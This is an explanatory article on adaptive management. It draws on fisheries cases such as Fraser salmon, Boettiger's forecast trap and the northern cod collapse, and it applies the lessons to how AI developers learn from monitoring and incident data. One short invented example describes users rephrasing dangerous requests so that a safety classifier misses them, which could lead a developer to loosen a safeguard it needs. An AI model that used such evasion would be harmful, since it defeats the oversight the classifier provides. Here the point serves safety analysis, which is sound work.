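# Adaptive management of deployed AI systems: can learning from monitoring data and incident reports make safety decisions worse?

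## Adaptive management and how AI developers learn from deployment

Adaptive management is a way of running a system that nobody fully understands. The manager makes a decision, watches what happens, and uses the result to update their understanding of the system before the next decision. Ecologists developed the practice in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and rivers, where managers have to make decisions, such as setting this year's catch limit, even if the science is unfinished. AI developers now do something similar. They release a system, watch how people use it, collect reports of what went wrong, and change the system or its safeguards. This kind of learning usually helps, but fisheries scientists have known since at least the 1980s that it can also keep a manager committed to a poor decision for decades, and the same may be true of AI developers.

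### Origins and the loop

Adaptive management grew out of dissatisfaction with environmental impact assessment. Governments would design a dam or a pipeline first and then review its environmental effects in a single study, as if the ecosystem did not change. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978) proposed replacing this review with a process that continues after the project has begun. C. S. Holling, a Canadian ecologist, led the group, which worked partly at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna.

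Holling and colleagues started from ordinary trial and error, which works only if the experiment does not destroy the experimenter or change the environment irreversibly, and if the experimenter is willing to start again after a failure. They thought that large modern projects increasingly break these conditions, sometimes because the damage is permanent and sometimes because so much money and prestige has gone into a plan that nobody will give it up. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary for managers, gave the example of forest fires. Decades of fire prevention let brush and young trees build up under the conifers, even though each year with few fires would have looked like a success. The fires that did start then burned hot enough to kill the big trees.

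Carl Walters, a member of the same group, and Ray Hilborn supplied much of the mathematics. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, worked out how to vary fishing rates to gain information about a stock. Three years later, Walters and Hilborn (1978), in *Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management*, complained that fisheries managers typically built one best-guess model, fished a little more cautiously than its results suggested, and seldom treated failures as tests. They wrote that "we bury our mistakes instead of learning from them". Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, gives the fullest statement of the method. One of its cases, the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia, is simple enough to illustrate the whole loop.

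The loop begins with modelling. The manager writes down several candidate models, which are mathematical descriptions of the system that all fit the record so far but predict different things outside it. For the Fraser, Walters had records from 1939 to 1973 of how many adults spawned and how many of their offspring came back four years later. Within that range, more spawners meant more returning fish, roughly in proportion. Beyond it, returns might level off, or they might peak and then fall as the spawning grounds became crowded. In an exercise for students he gave each possibility a formula, with *S* for spawners and *R* for returning fish, both in millions:

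- levelling off: *R* = *S* / (0.1237 + 0.1025 *S*)
- peaking and falling: *R* = *S* × exp(1.96 − 0.44 *S*)

Random variation of about 30 per cent from year to year comes on top.

Next the manager acts, by deciding how many fish to let past the nets, and monitors, by counting what comes back. Then comes the comparison. Each candidate model predicted a return, and the manager shifts confidence towards whichever came closer. Bayes' theorem gives the rule. Let *p* be the probability that the manager assigns to the falling curve, and let *L* and *L′* be the likelihoods of the actual count under the falling and the levelling curve. The revised probability is

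*p*(new) = *pL* / [*pL* + (1 − *p*)*L′*].

Finally, the manager revises the policy to suit the new probabilities, and the cycle repeats. Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, describe this cycle as standard practice and add a slower one around it, in which the people involved reconsider the objectives, the options and the monitoring.

How much a manager learns depends heavily on the action taken. With one million spawners, the two curves predict returns of 4.4 and 4.6 million, and with that much random variation a manager would need more than 800 annual counts to tell them apart with a 5 per cent chance of error. With four million spawners, they predict 7.5 and 4.9 million, and about half a dozen counts would be enough. By Bayes' rule, a manager who starts at even odds, lets four million fish spawn and counts five million back should then give the falling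 curve a probability of about 71 per cent. If the manager instead lets one million spawn and counts 4.5 million back, that probability should stay at 50 per cent.

Each extra fish left to spawn is one fewer to sell this year. When Walters and Hilborn proposed letting more fish through, some biologists objected that fishermen would lose income and lose faith in the managers, and that basic research could settle the matter without disturbing the fishery. A gradual increase would be a poor compromise, because at two million spawners the formulas still give similar predictions, 6.1 and 5.9 million. Walters called such small steps "tinkering" and advised against them because they annoy the industry and resolve almost nothing.

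### Passive and active learning

Suppose a driver has two routes to work. The motorway takes 30 minutes. The back road normally takes 25, but she has tried it only once, on a day with roadworks, when it took 35. If she always drives the route she believes is faster and notes the time each morning, she is learning passively, because she acts on her best estimate and learns only from the data that produces. After a year she knows the motorway's average to within seconds but still has only one, misleading observation of the back road. If she instead spends a week on the back road, partly to find out how long it takes, she is learning actively. She risks losing 25 minutes that week if her old estimate was right, but she could find a route that saves her five minutes every morning.

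*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) gives similar formal definitions. A passive manager fits a single best model to the history and acts as though it were correct. An active manager keeps a range of candidate models and chooses a policy that balances short-term results against the long-term value of knowing which model is right. Walters and Holling raised two objections to the passive approach. Passive management tends to confuse the effects of management with those of the environment, since a stock may recover because fishing fell or because the ocean improved. It can also miss a better policy when the right and wrong models predict the same thing under the policy the wrong model recommends. The driver faces this second problem, as does a salmon manager who keeps to one million spawners.

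Passive learning can still work when decisions change in response to new data. If the motorway slows to 40 minutes for a month, the driver will switch to the back road and discover her mistake without having planned an experiment. Walters made the same point about fisheries: estimates jump around as new data arrive, so a manager who followed them mechanically would vary the catch enough to learn a good deal. But he several times watched analysts get a new estimate far from the old one, check frantically for an arithmetic error, find none, and then discard the new estimate and carry on as before. Their caution was reasonable, since new data are often faulty, but it removed the variation that made passive learning work.

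### The developer's loop

For an AI developer, the counterpart to the candidate models is its risk model, which consists of its beliefs about how its deployed system behaves, what can go wrong, and how well the safeguards work. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list what a developer has to settle when planning risk management, including the system's intended uses, foreseeable misuses and operating conditions, and where the system ends once customers connect it to tools and other software. They also found that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems. Much of a typical risk model therefore probably exists only as staff's working assumptions, which makes it hard to check.

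Acting means releasing the system, to everyone or to a chosen group, with a particular set of safeguards. Monitoring then draws on several kinds of data, each with its own blind spots:

- Usage logs record what people asked and how the system responded, but only for people who have access and only for what they chose to try.
- Automated classifiers are programs that scan conversations and flag suspect ones. Staff mostly look at what the classifier flags, so its misses stay out of sight.
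- User ratings, such as a thumbs-up, measure whether a person liked an answer, which is a different matter from whether the answer was sound or safe.
- A/B tests give two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. They are the nearest thing in the developer's ordinary routine to active learning, although they can only detect what the developer has decided to measure.
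- Incident reports come from users, outside researchers, staff and, increasingly, legal duties to report. They cover harm that somebody noticed and traced to the system.

Based on these data, the developer may release the system more widely, restrict who can use it or for what, retrain it, patch a safeguard around it, roll back to an earlier version, or withdraw it. *Adaptive Management for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the National Research Council's guidance for the US Army Corps of Engineers, warned against mistaking monitoring for adaptive management, because more data will not produce better decisions without a way to carry the findings into the next decision and the will to act on them. The same warning applies to an AI developer that has excellent logs but no rule for using them.

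The nearest thing to such a rule is the safety framework, a public document in which a company sets out how it will find and limit the most serious risks of its AI systems. Twelve companies published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and California's SB-53 law now requires large developers to publish one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The adaptive core of their standard is that a company should choose measurable indicators of both risk and safeguard performance, and link them with a rule that when risk passes a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too, and if they cannot, the company pauses. The company should also keep rechecking the safeguards after release, because they may work less well in use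 than in testing and because attackers improve.

Suppose a company decides that once its system can break into a standard test network unaided, its filters must stop 99 per cent of a fixed set of attempts to get help with such break-ins. If a later check finds that new tricks have lowered the figure to 90 per cent, the rule requires the company to improve the filters or impose a restriction.

The real frameworks fell well short of this, and Stelling and colleagues gave them a median score of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider", and several companies had weakened theirs in later revisions without a clear justification. For adaptive management, the missing justification matters more than the low score. A company may relax a safeguard because the evidence showed it was unnecessary or because a competitor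 had none. Without a record of the reasons, an outsider can't tell which, whereas on the Fraser anyone with the counts could recompute *p*.

AI developers can also face a problem much like the salmon manager's. Suppose, again as an invented case, that a developer installs a new classifier for dangerous requests and the number of flags halves within a month. Fewer people may be making such requests, or people may have learned to phrase them so that the classifier misses them. Both risk models predict the same fall in flags, and a passive learner who favours the first may conclude that the safeguard can be loosened. An active learner would pay people to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, because the second model predicts more dangerous requests there than the first does.

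### When learning makes a decision worse

Walters held that managers should experiment only when the result could change a decision. He described two candidate models that give different predictions about whether a stock would recover from very low numbers but imply exactly the same recommended stock size. A manager might be curious about which model is right, but should not run an experiment to find out.

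The value of information is the result of deciding with some data minus the result of deciding without it, both measured by the manager's own objective. For a fishery, the objective may be the catch over many years; for a developer's safety decisions, it may be harm avoided, weighed against the system's usefulness. Learning makes a decision worse when this value is negative, meaning that the manager would have done better to ignore the data.

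Walters and Holling illustrate the calculation with a small table. The manager can keep the present policy or let the stock grow as an experiment, and the long-term values are scaled so that the present policy has a value of 1.

| | The present stock is already best | A larger stock would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Let the stock grow | 0.5 | 2.0 |

At even odds the experiment is worth 1.25 on average, so a manager who wants the highest average will choose it. If someone could tell the manager in advance which column is true, the manager would get 1.0 or 2.0, an average of 1.5, so that information is worth 0.25. Suppose a larger stock really would be better, but fewer fish return in the years just before the experiment because ocean conditions are poor. The manager takes this as a sign that the river cannot support more fish and cancels the experiment.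 The result is 1.0, where ignoring the data would have brought 2.0, so the value of those data was −1.0.

A single case in which learning makes a decision worse may be bad luck. It would be more serious if learning made decisions worse on average, over all the data the manager might have received. According to a standard result in decision theory, this should not happen when the information is free and the manager reasons correctly from the right set of candidate models.

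Learning slowly and giving up a lot to learn are separate problems. A salmon manager who would need 800 years of counts is learning slowly, and the data have almost no value but do no harm. A manager who lets the stock grow and discovers that the old level was best has given up a lot to learn this, but may still use the answer well. Likewise, a developer that spends months reviewing logs and finds nothing has wasted money, but one that misreads the logs and removes a safeguard it needed has made a worse decision than it would have made without the logs.

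Lock-in, the state in which a poor policy keeps producing data that confirm the beliefs behind it, can belong to either group. The driver on the motorway is locked in, but her records do her no harm, because she would take the motorway without them too. There is stronger evidence from fisheries that following the data can do harm. Walters reports analyses by Hilborn of managers who refit a simple model every year and adjust the fishing to match. They did very well when the stock was unfished at the start, but often failed badly when it had been overfished before the records began, because they never detected the depletion from their estimates and their policy kept the stock low. Donald Ludwig and Hilborn later found only one reliable way to prevent this, which was to set the updating rule aside at first and not fish for 10 to 20 years. Walters thought the overfished start was the usual one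 in practice, because good data seldom exist from a fishery's early years.

No published study appears to have compared an AI developer's safety decisions with the ones it would have made had it ignored its deployment data. Any claim that learning from deployment can make those decisions worse is therefore an inference. It rests on the fact that, in both adaptive management and AI deployment, the manager's own decisions determine which data arrive next. The question is under what conditions this makes learning harmful, and how many of those conditions hold for a company that releases an AI system and monitors it.

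## A simulated fishery where learning lowered the catch

The value of information is almost impossible to measure in a real fishery, because nobody can run the same fishery twice, once with a manager who learns from the data and once with a manager who ignores them. In *The Forecast Trap* (2022), Carl Boettiger, an ecologist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this comparison in simulated fisheries and found cases in which the manager who learned caught far less. He calls this a "forecast trap". The manager's chosen model keeps predicting the data well, so the manager grows increasingly confident while catches stay low.

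### Bass, cormorants and herring

Boettiger's opening example involves no learning. It only shows that one model can forecast better than another and still lead to a worse decision.

The simulated coast has five species: three kinds of herring that compete with each other, and the striped bass and cormorants that eat them. The manager wants to catch bass and herring but also protect the cormorants, so half of the score comes from the cormorants and a quarter from each catch. The manager counts the bass and cormorants but not the herring, and must set the fishing effort at the start and cannot change it later.

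The two candidate models both lump the herring together as a single species. Model A has the right food web. Model B leaves out the link between bass and herring and oversimplifies the one between herring and cormorants. Both models are consistent with the limited historical data.

Boettiger worked out the best fishing effort for each model and applied it to the simulated coast. Model A accurately forecast a steady decline in the numbers of bass and cormorants for years ahead, and the manager using it ended up with 38 per cent of the highest attainable score. Model B predicted too many bass and too few cormorants, and the actual numbers were well outside its predicted range, yet its policy scored almost the maximum.

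Boettiger admits that this may raise more questions than it answers. A reader could reasonably suspect that Model B's good policy was luck, since the example doesn't explain how such a poor description of the coast led to it.

### One stock and two models

A simpler example does explain it. There is now one species, and the manager wants the largest catch over the long run. Each year the manager counts the stock, sets a catch limit, and a year later compares the new count with what each candidate model predicted. *The Forecast Trap* (2021), the draft that Boettiger submitted to the journal *Ecology Letters*, gives the equations. With *Y* for the stock left in the water after fishing, and leaving out the random variation, yearly growth is:

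- Model 1: 2*Y*(1 − *Y*/16)
- Model 2: 0.5*Y*(1 − *Y*/10)
- the true process: 0.002*Y*⁴(1 − *Y*/10)

The manager knows only Model 1 and Model 2. Both are versions of a standard textbook curve that cannot match the true curve, whatever its parameter values, so the set of candidate models is misspecified.

In 1979 W. J. Reed proved that the best policy for a fishery like this is to hold the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch everything above that, though discounting future catches shifts the answer slightly. Growth peaks at a stock of 8 in both the true process and Model 1, but at 5 in Model 2. A manager who believes Model 1 will therefore choose the best policy, even though Model 1 greatly overestimates growth. With 8 units left in the water, it predicts growth of 8, when the true figure is about 1.6. Model 2 predicts 0.8, which is much closer.

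Boettiger compared the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a kind of score on which no forecast can expect to beat the true process. For a prediction with mean *µ* and standard deviation *σ*, and an actual count *x*, the score is

−(*x* − *µ*)² / *σ*² − log *σ*.

A forecast scores lower if it misses or if it is so vague that it could hardly miss. Every forecast was made before the count that tested it, so Model 2 could not score higher by overfitting (matching the quirks of old data). Over 100 simulated runs of 100 years each, Model 2 forecast far better than Model 1, both when the stock was left alone and when the manager fished it. Yet managing by Model 2 left fewer fish and earned less money than managing by Model 1.

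Boettiger then let the manager learn. The manager started out 99 per cent sure of Model 1, revised that figure by Bayes' theorem after each count, and set the next catch accordingly. This setup favoured the manager, who began with the best policy and so could not fail merely by never having tried it. A single count made the manager nearly certain of Model 2 instead. According to the draft's equations, when 8 units are left in the water, Model 1 predicts a count of 16 the following year, but the average count is 9.6. Random variation of about 5 per cent cannot explain a gap that large.

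From then on the manager fished the stock down to the level that is best under Model 2, and each new count strengthened the belief in Model 2. Another simulated manager set a new catch limit every year but never revised the original 99 per cent belief in Model 1, and had more fish and larger catches. Boettiger repeated the comparison with 42 candidate models, all versions of the same textbook curve with different parameter values. The learning manager again quickly abandoned Model 1, spread the probability over several curves that were more plausible, and still did worse than the manager who never learned.

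Boettiger reports that with two models the learning manager achieved "-58% of the value of having used model 1 alone", and gives −32 per cent for the run with 42 models. These figures must be losses, because value is the sum of discounted catches and cannot be negative. The learning manager therefore got 42 per cent of Model 1's value in the two-model run and 68 per cent in the other. The baseline is a manager who uses only Model 1, but one who stays 99 per cent sure of it would fish almost identically. The 2021 draft gives a different figure for the two-model run, 31 per cent of Model 1's value. In a rough check with the draft's equations, a stock held at 5 yields 0.63 units a year and a stock held at 8 yields 1.64, which supports a loss of about this size.

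Boettiger also writes that a manager using Model 2 would see little sign of a flaw, because stock sizes and catches keep matching the predictions. This seems too strong, given the draft's equations. If 5 units stay in the water, Model 2 predicts a count of 6.25, but the average count is about 5.6. That error is small for an estimate of a fish stock, but the manager expects to catch 1.25 units and on average catches only half that. A manager who kept a running average of the catches would eventually notice the shortfall.

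### Why free information should not hurt

Boettiger's result seems to contradict a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that free information cannot lower expected utility, which is the average value of a decision's possible results, weighted by the decision-maker's own probabilities.

Suppose a manager has to choose a policy and can look at some data first. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability that the manager gives to candidate model *m*, and *U*(*a*, *m*) the result of policy *a* if *m* is true. Without the data, the manager chooses the policy with the best average, and expects

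*V*(without) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*m*) *U*(*a*, *m*).

Call that policy *a*₀. With data *d*, the manager first revises each probability to *P*(*m*|*d*) and then chooses. Before seeing the data, the manager therefore expects

*V*(with) = Σ *P*(*d*) × [max over *a* of Σ *P*(*m*|*d*) *U*(*a*, *m*)].

The manager can still choose *a*₀ whatever the data are, so the term in brackets is never smaller than the value *a*₀ would give. Averaged over all possible data, *a*₀ gives exactly *V*(without), because the revised probabilities average out to the original ones. *V*(with) therefore cannot be smaller than *V*(without), and it is larger if there is any chance that the data will reveal a better policy.

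The proof assumes that the data are free and that collecting them does not change anything the policy's success depends on. It also assumes that the manager has a definite probability for each model, revises beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) considers people who have only a range of probabilities, such as "somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent". Some decision theories allow these people to turn down free evidence, and others require them to. The paper favours theories that allow it but don't require it.

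None of these conditions requires any of the candidate models to be true. In the formula, *P*(*d*) is the probability the manager assigns to seeing the data, based on the candidate models. Boettiger's result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about what the manager expects, while Boettiger measured what the manager got when the data came from a process that was not among the candidates.

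Free information can also lead to a worse decision when the true model is in the set, if data from an unusual year happen to favor a wrong one. More data will usually correct that error, but in the forecast trap they make the manager more confident in the wrong model.

### An example to check by hand

This invented example shows both the theorem and the trap, using arithmetic that can be checked on a calculator. It also removes the weakness in Boettiger's version, because here the wrong model predicts the catch perfectly.

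Let *x* be the stock left in the water. The true yearly growth is *x*(1 − (*x*/100)³). It peaks at a stock of 63, where the manager can catch 47.2 a year forever. The two candidate models are:

- Model 1: *x*(1 − *x*/126), which peaks at 63
- Model 2: 1.75*x*(1 − *x*/100), which peaks at 50

| Stock left in the water | True growth | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.75 | 30.2 | 43.75 |
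| 63 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 40.8 |
| 75 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 32.8 |

The random noise has a standard deviation of 5. The manager starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of Model 1, holds the stock at 63 for two years, then picks a level to keep. Good's conditions all hold. The manager would have held the stock at 63 anyway, so the data are free, and counting the fish does not change how fast they grow.

In a typical year the stock grows by 47.2. Model 1's prediction is too low by almost 16 and Model 2's by about 6.5. If those errors are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the data favour Model 2 by a factor of

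exp[(*e*₁² − *e*₂²) / (2 × 5²)],

which comes to about 62. The odds for Model 1 therefore fall from 99 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1 after one such year, and to 1 to 39 after two. Bad luck has little to do with it, since the noise would leave the manager favouring Model 2 after two years in about nine cases out of ten.

The manager now moves the stock to 50. It grows by 43.75 a year on average, exactly what Model 2 predicts, so even a careful running average will not reveal a problem. Model 1 predicts only 30.2, so each typical year multiplies the odds for Model 2 by another factor of 40. Fishing the stock down from 63 to 50 yields a one-off extra catch of 13, but the manager then catches 3.5 less every year, and within four years the total loss exceeds that gain.

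At the start, the manager gave Model 2 only a 1 per cent chance of being right. If it was right, moving the stock from 63 to 50 would raise the yearly catch from 40.8 to 43.75. The manager could therefore expect to gain only about 0.03 a year from knowing for certain which of the two models was right. That value is small but positive, as the theorem requires. Under the true process, however, the value of the information was about −3.5 a year in the long run. The expected gain was calculated from two models that were both wrong, and the manager had never considered the true one.

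### Ways out

The manager could discover the problem by letting the stock rise to 75. Model 2 predicts growth of 32.8 at that level, but the true average is 43.4. The gap is about twice a single year's noise, and after four years at 75 it would be too large to attribute to chance.

But the manager has no reason to try this. Model 2 predicts that a stock of 75 would reduce the catch by 11 units every year. The actual reduction would be about 0.4 units a year, apart from the 25 units left in the water to build up the stock. Even active learning would not help, because this manager is already sure which candidate model is right. Boettiger therefore suggests that managers sometimes try actions that are not the best choice under any of their models, though he says this is not always a good idea.

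A Bayesian comparison of the two models would still favour Model 2 after the experiment. At 75, Model 1 predicts growth of 30.4, which is even further from the truth than Model 2's prediction. To interpret the experiment, the manager also has to check whether Model 2 fits the data at all. Boettiger connects this with double-loop learning, in which people can question the whole set of models as well.

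Adding more models can remove the trap. A footnote in the 2021 draft of *The Forecast Trap* explains that a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can fit many different curves, would find the right policy for Boettiger's single stock, given enough data from enough different stock sizes. The invented example shows why the range of stock sizes matters. Suppose the manager adds the true curve to the candidate models when the stock is already at 50. At that size, the true curve and Model 2 both predict growth of 43.75, so counts taken there cannot distinguish them. If the manager considers the two curves equally likely, the best compromise is a stock of about 57, where their predictions differ and the manager can begin to learn which is right. If the manager gives the true curve a 1 per cent chance, the stock stays at 50 and the counts don't change that probability.

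Boettiger also suggests looking for a policy that works acceptably under many different models, rather than the best policy under the model that forecasts best. Fisheries agencies do a version of this when they test catch rules on many simulated stocks before using them. A rule can also work without forecasts, by raising the catch slightly if the stock has grown and lowering it slightly otherwise. Such a rule is not optimal, but it works reasonably well for many kinds of stock. Adopting a more cautious objective, such as avoiding the worst regret, does not help if the manager still picks models by how well they forecast.

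An AI developer could have the same problem, although this is an inference and Boettiger did not study that case. A developer's risk model might predict next month's flags and complaints almost perfectly under the present safeguards and still be wrong about what would happen under different ones, which the developer needs to know when deciding whether to change the safeguards.

### How much the simulations prove

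Boettiger says that examples like these cannot show how common the trap is. According to the 2021 draft, the trap can occur when more than one model leads to the best policy and the true process is not among the candidate models. Both conditions probably hold in most real fisheries, but they don't guarantee that the trap will occur.

The draft argues that the trap may be more common than it looks. Real managers tend to use simple rules, such as taking a fixed share of the stock, and many models lead to the same simple rule. A manager's set of models is therefore more likely to include one with the right policy than one with the right forecasts, and learning may then discard the model with the right policy in favour of one that forecasts better. Boettiger expects the trap to be more common where the system is complex, the manager sees only part of it, and there are few actions to choose from.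 This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on a real fishery.

Nobody would have good grounds for starting out 99 per cent sure of a model that predicts a count of 16 when the average is 9.6. Boettiger gave the manager the right policy at the start, and the manager lost it by learning from the data. If the manager had started out 99 per cent sure of Model 2, ignoring the data would have been no better than following them. Boettiger explains the result by saying that the manager who never learned kept a more uncertain view and so had a more robust policy, but a manager who is 99 per cent sure is hardly uncertain. The simulations show that learning can destroy a good policy, but they give no reason to think that a manager who ignores the data will start with one.

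As of late 2026, no published reply appears to dispute the result. In the closest later work, Thompson et al. (2025) simulated controlling an invasive species under policies that change as monitoring data arrive. The actions with the best outcomes often did not produce the most accurate estimates of how the system worked, and results improved when more effort went into removing the species than into monitoring it. This supports the narrower point that getting accurate estimates and getting good outcomes can require different actions, but it does not show that learning made anything worse.

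### Trouble with the right equation

Data can also mislead a manager who has the right growth curve. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (Memarzadeh and Boettiger, 2018) gives the example of a stock that a manager wants to hold at 50 per cent of its natural maximum. Four yearly counts come in at 51, 54, 49 and 51, so the manager allows catches of 1, 4, 0 and 1. The next count is 75. A manager who trusts that count will allow a catch of 25, which will remove about half the stock if the count was wrong and the stock is still near 50.

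Memarzadeh and Boettiger gave simulated managers the correct growth curve and added errors to the fish counts. When the errors reached about 15 per cent, many of the stocks went extinct under a manager who treated every count as exact. A manager who weighed each count against the earlier ones, and allowed for error when planning ahead, kept the stock near its most productive size and earned more. Overestimating the errors did almost no harm. These results fit Good's theorem, since the manager who treated counts as exact was not revising beliefs correctly.

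A shortage of varied data causes a different problem. *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources* (Holden and Ellner, 2016) describes an online game in which students at two universities in New York State managed a simulated herring fishery. Each student played eight practice turns and then 21 scored turns. Holden and Ellner later replayed every game, with the same random events, using a computer program that learned passively. The program fitted a growth curve to the data from the student's practice turns, fished as if that curve were correct, and refitted it after each turn.

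Even when the program had the right form of equation and only needed to estimate the numbers in it, it sometimes did badly, almost always by overfishing. This tended to happen when the random variation was large and the student had left about the same amount of fish in the water on every practice turn, so the program had data on only a narrow range of stock sizes. After all 21 turns, its estimate of the number that controls the maximum stock was still wrong by more than a quarter in over 40 per cent of the games. Holden and Ellner think the same is likely in real fisheries, because the records of long-overfished stocks cover only low numbers, and a simple model fitted to those records may recommend more overfishing.

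But the students usually did much worse. They earned 65 per cent of the best possible profit on average, and only 11 per cent of them earned more than 90 per cent of it. Most did worse than the program even when Holden and Ellner deliberately gave it the wrong growth curve. The students saw the data too, so this comparison does not measure the value of information, and only two of them had any experience of managing fisheries. Still, the result suggests that anyone who distrusts a model should consider what would replace it.

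A second game, with salmon, was harder because the fish had distinct age groups. A program that modelled the age groups averaged 98 per cent of the best possible profit, while the students averaged 64 per cent. A program that left age out averaged 72 per cent and did better than about two-thirds of the students, but in its worst games it left so few fish that the fishery crashed, and it earned less than the worst student. Holden and Ellner recommend that managers use models more often, but that people be ready to step in when a model's recommendation appears risky.

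## Northern cod: the collapse of 1992 and the reopening of 2024

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, and in the 1960s they supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. In the 1980s Canadian scientists estimated the size of the stock every year, and the government used their estimates to set a catch limit, but the stock still collapsed. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW (2025), a website on fisheries science. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, after scientists had revised their model of the stock and lowered the threshold below which they call it critically depleted.

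The collapse and the reopening show two different problems for a manager who learns from data. Before the collapse, the data made the stock look larger than it was. Since 2023, the argument has mostly been about the threshold and whether it should change when the data change.

### How the assessments went wrong

Foreign trawlers took most of the record catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and by 1978 the yearly catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes. Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from the coast in 1977, cut the foreign fleets' share and kept fishing light so that the stock could rebuild. By 1983 its scientists thought the stock had rebuilt and advised a higher fishing rate. From 1982 the fleet caught between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes a year.

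Baird, Bishop and Murphy (1991), in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, describe what happened next. All three worked for the Canadian fisheries department, and Baird and Bishop had written the 1987 assessment. The scientists could estimate the stock's past size fairly well from catch records, because once a generation of fish is gone, the number caught at each age shows roughly how large it must have been. This method does not work for fish still in the sea, so the scientists also needed an index, a measurement that rises and falls with the number of fish. They had two, the commercial catch rate (how much the fleet caught for a given amount of fishing) and a research vessel survey.

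The survey always gave the more pessimistic estimate. The scientists usually settled on a figure about halfway between the estimates from the two indices, although they had no good reason to give either index any particular weight. They also used three statistical criteria to choose the best fit, but these nearly always gave different answers, so the choice was partly subjective.

Then the 1986 survey found far more cod than earlier surveys. The scientists doubted that the stock could have grown so fast, but they already suspected that the 1984 and 1985 surveys had undercounted the cod. The water near the seabed had been unusually cold in those years, which could have kept cod away from the survey's nets. Those surveys had also found fewer of some flatfish that hardly anyone was catching. The jump in 1986 was easier to believe once the scientists discounted those two years, and it also brought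 the survey closer to the catch rates.

In 1987 they therefore estimated the 1986 stock at about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over. By 1990 they thought it had been only about 60 per cent of that, or 900,000 tonnes. A catch of 250,000 tonnes, typical for those years, would be 17 per cent of the first estimate but 28 per cent of the second.

The earlier assessments had been much too high as well. Fisheries scientists call it a retrospective pattern when new data keep shifting past estimates in the same direction. They test for one by rerunning the model without the latest years of data and comparing the result with the full version. A downward pattern is dangerous because managers set each quota from the newest estimate, which later data will lower.

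The mid-1980s quotas were too high because the scientists had misread their data. By early 1989 they had found the mistake. At Canada's usual target fishing rate, their new estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989. The government still set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, which the scientists expected to leave the stock about the same size a year later. The fleet reported catching about 250,000 tonnes.

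### Catch rates that hide a decline

Many accounts of the collapse put much of the blame on the commercial catch rates. The usual explanation starts from a simple formula. Let *N* be the number of fish and *I* the index:

*I* = *qNᵇ*

The number *q* measures how efficiently the fleet catches fish, and *b* measures how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If *b* is 1, the catch rate rises and falls in proportion to the stock, so a manager can read the stock's trend directly from the catch rate. If *b* is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock.

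A trawl fishery is likely to have a *b* below 1 because fishing crews go where the fish are, while a research vessel follows a fixed plan and tows its net whether or not fish are there. The offshore trawlers caught northern cod mostly in winter, when the fish gathered to spawn. If a shrinking stock still gathers in dense groups, and crews still find them, an hour's fishing can bring in nearly as much as before.

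Suppose that *b* is 0.5, so that the index follows the square root of the stock. A manager who assumes that *b* is 1 and tries to take 20 per cent of the stock each year will then take much more:

| True fall in the stock | Fall in the index | Share of the stock the manager really takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% | 28% |
| 75% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 68% | 63% |

When three-quarters of the fish have gone, the index has only halved. The manager therefore thinks there are twice as many fish as there are, and takes twice the intended share. Both the error and the overfishing grow as the stock shrinks. The manager cannot discover this from catch rates alone, because a 50 per cent fall in the index fits a halved stock with *b* = 1 and a stock reduced by three-quarters with *b* = 0.5 equally well.

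The index can also mislead if *q* changes. If crews buy better equipment or learn where to fish, the catch rate rises even though the stock hasn't grown. Baird and colleagues think this happened with northern cod. The catch-rate index more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet was becoming more efficient. For that reason, the scientists dropped the years before 1983 from the series in 1990.

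In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) tested the usual explanation by re-estimating the stock from the survey data alone. Including the catch rates had made the estimates too high in some years. But Shelton found no evidence that the scientists' assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

Baird and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion, at least for the years before 1985. They estimated that the stock grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the mid-1970s and 1984. With *b* at 0.5, that growth would have raised the catch rate by a factor of only 1.6, so the index would have understated the recovery. The actual index overstated it. A more efficient fleet can explain the overstatement, but a low *b* cannot. A low *b* could still have helped to hide the decline that followed.

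Shelton's comparison is about as close as anyone can come to measuring the value of information in this fishery, because it shows what the estimates would have been without one kind of data. Nobody knows, however, what quotas the government would have set from the lower estimates, and its decision in 1989 gives little reason to assume that those quotas would have been low enough.

### Overfishing or a natural die-off

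Between 1991 and 1992 the estimate of the stock available to the fishery fell by 500,000 tonnes. Government scientists suspected that something other than fishing had suddenly killed the cod, because the winter of 1991 had been unusually cold and the survey found far fewer fish than their model predicted.

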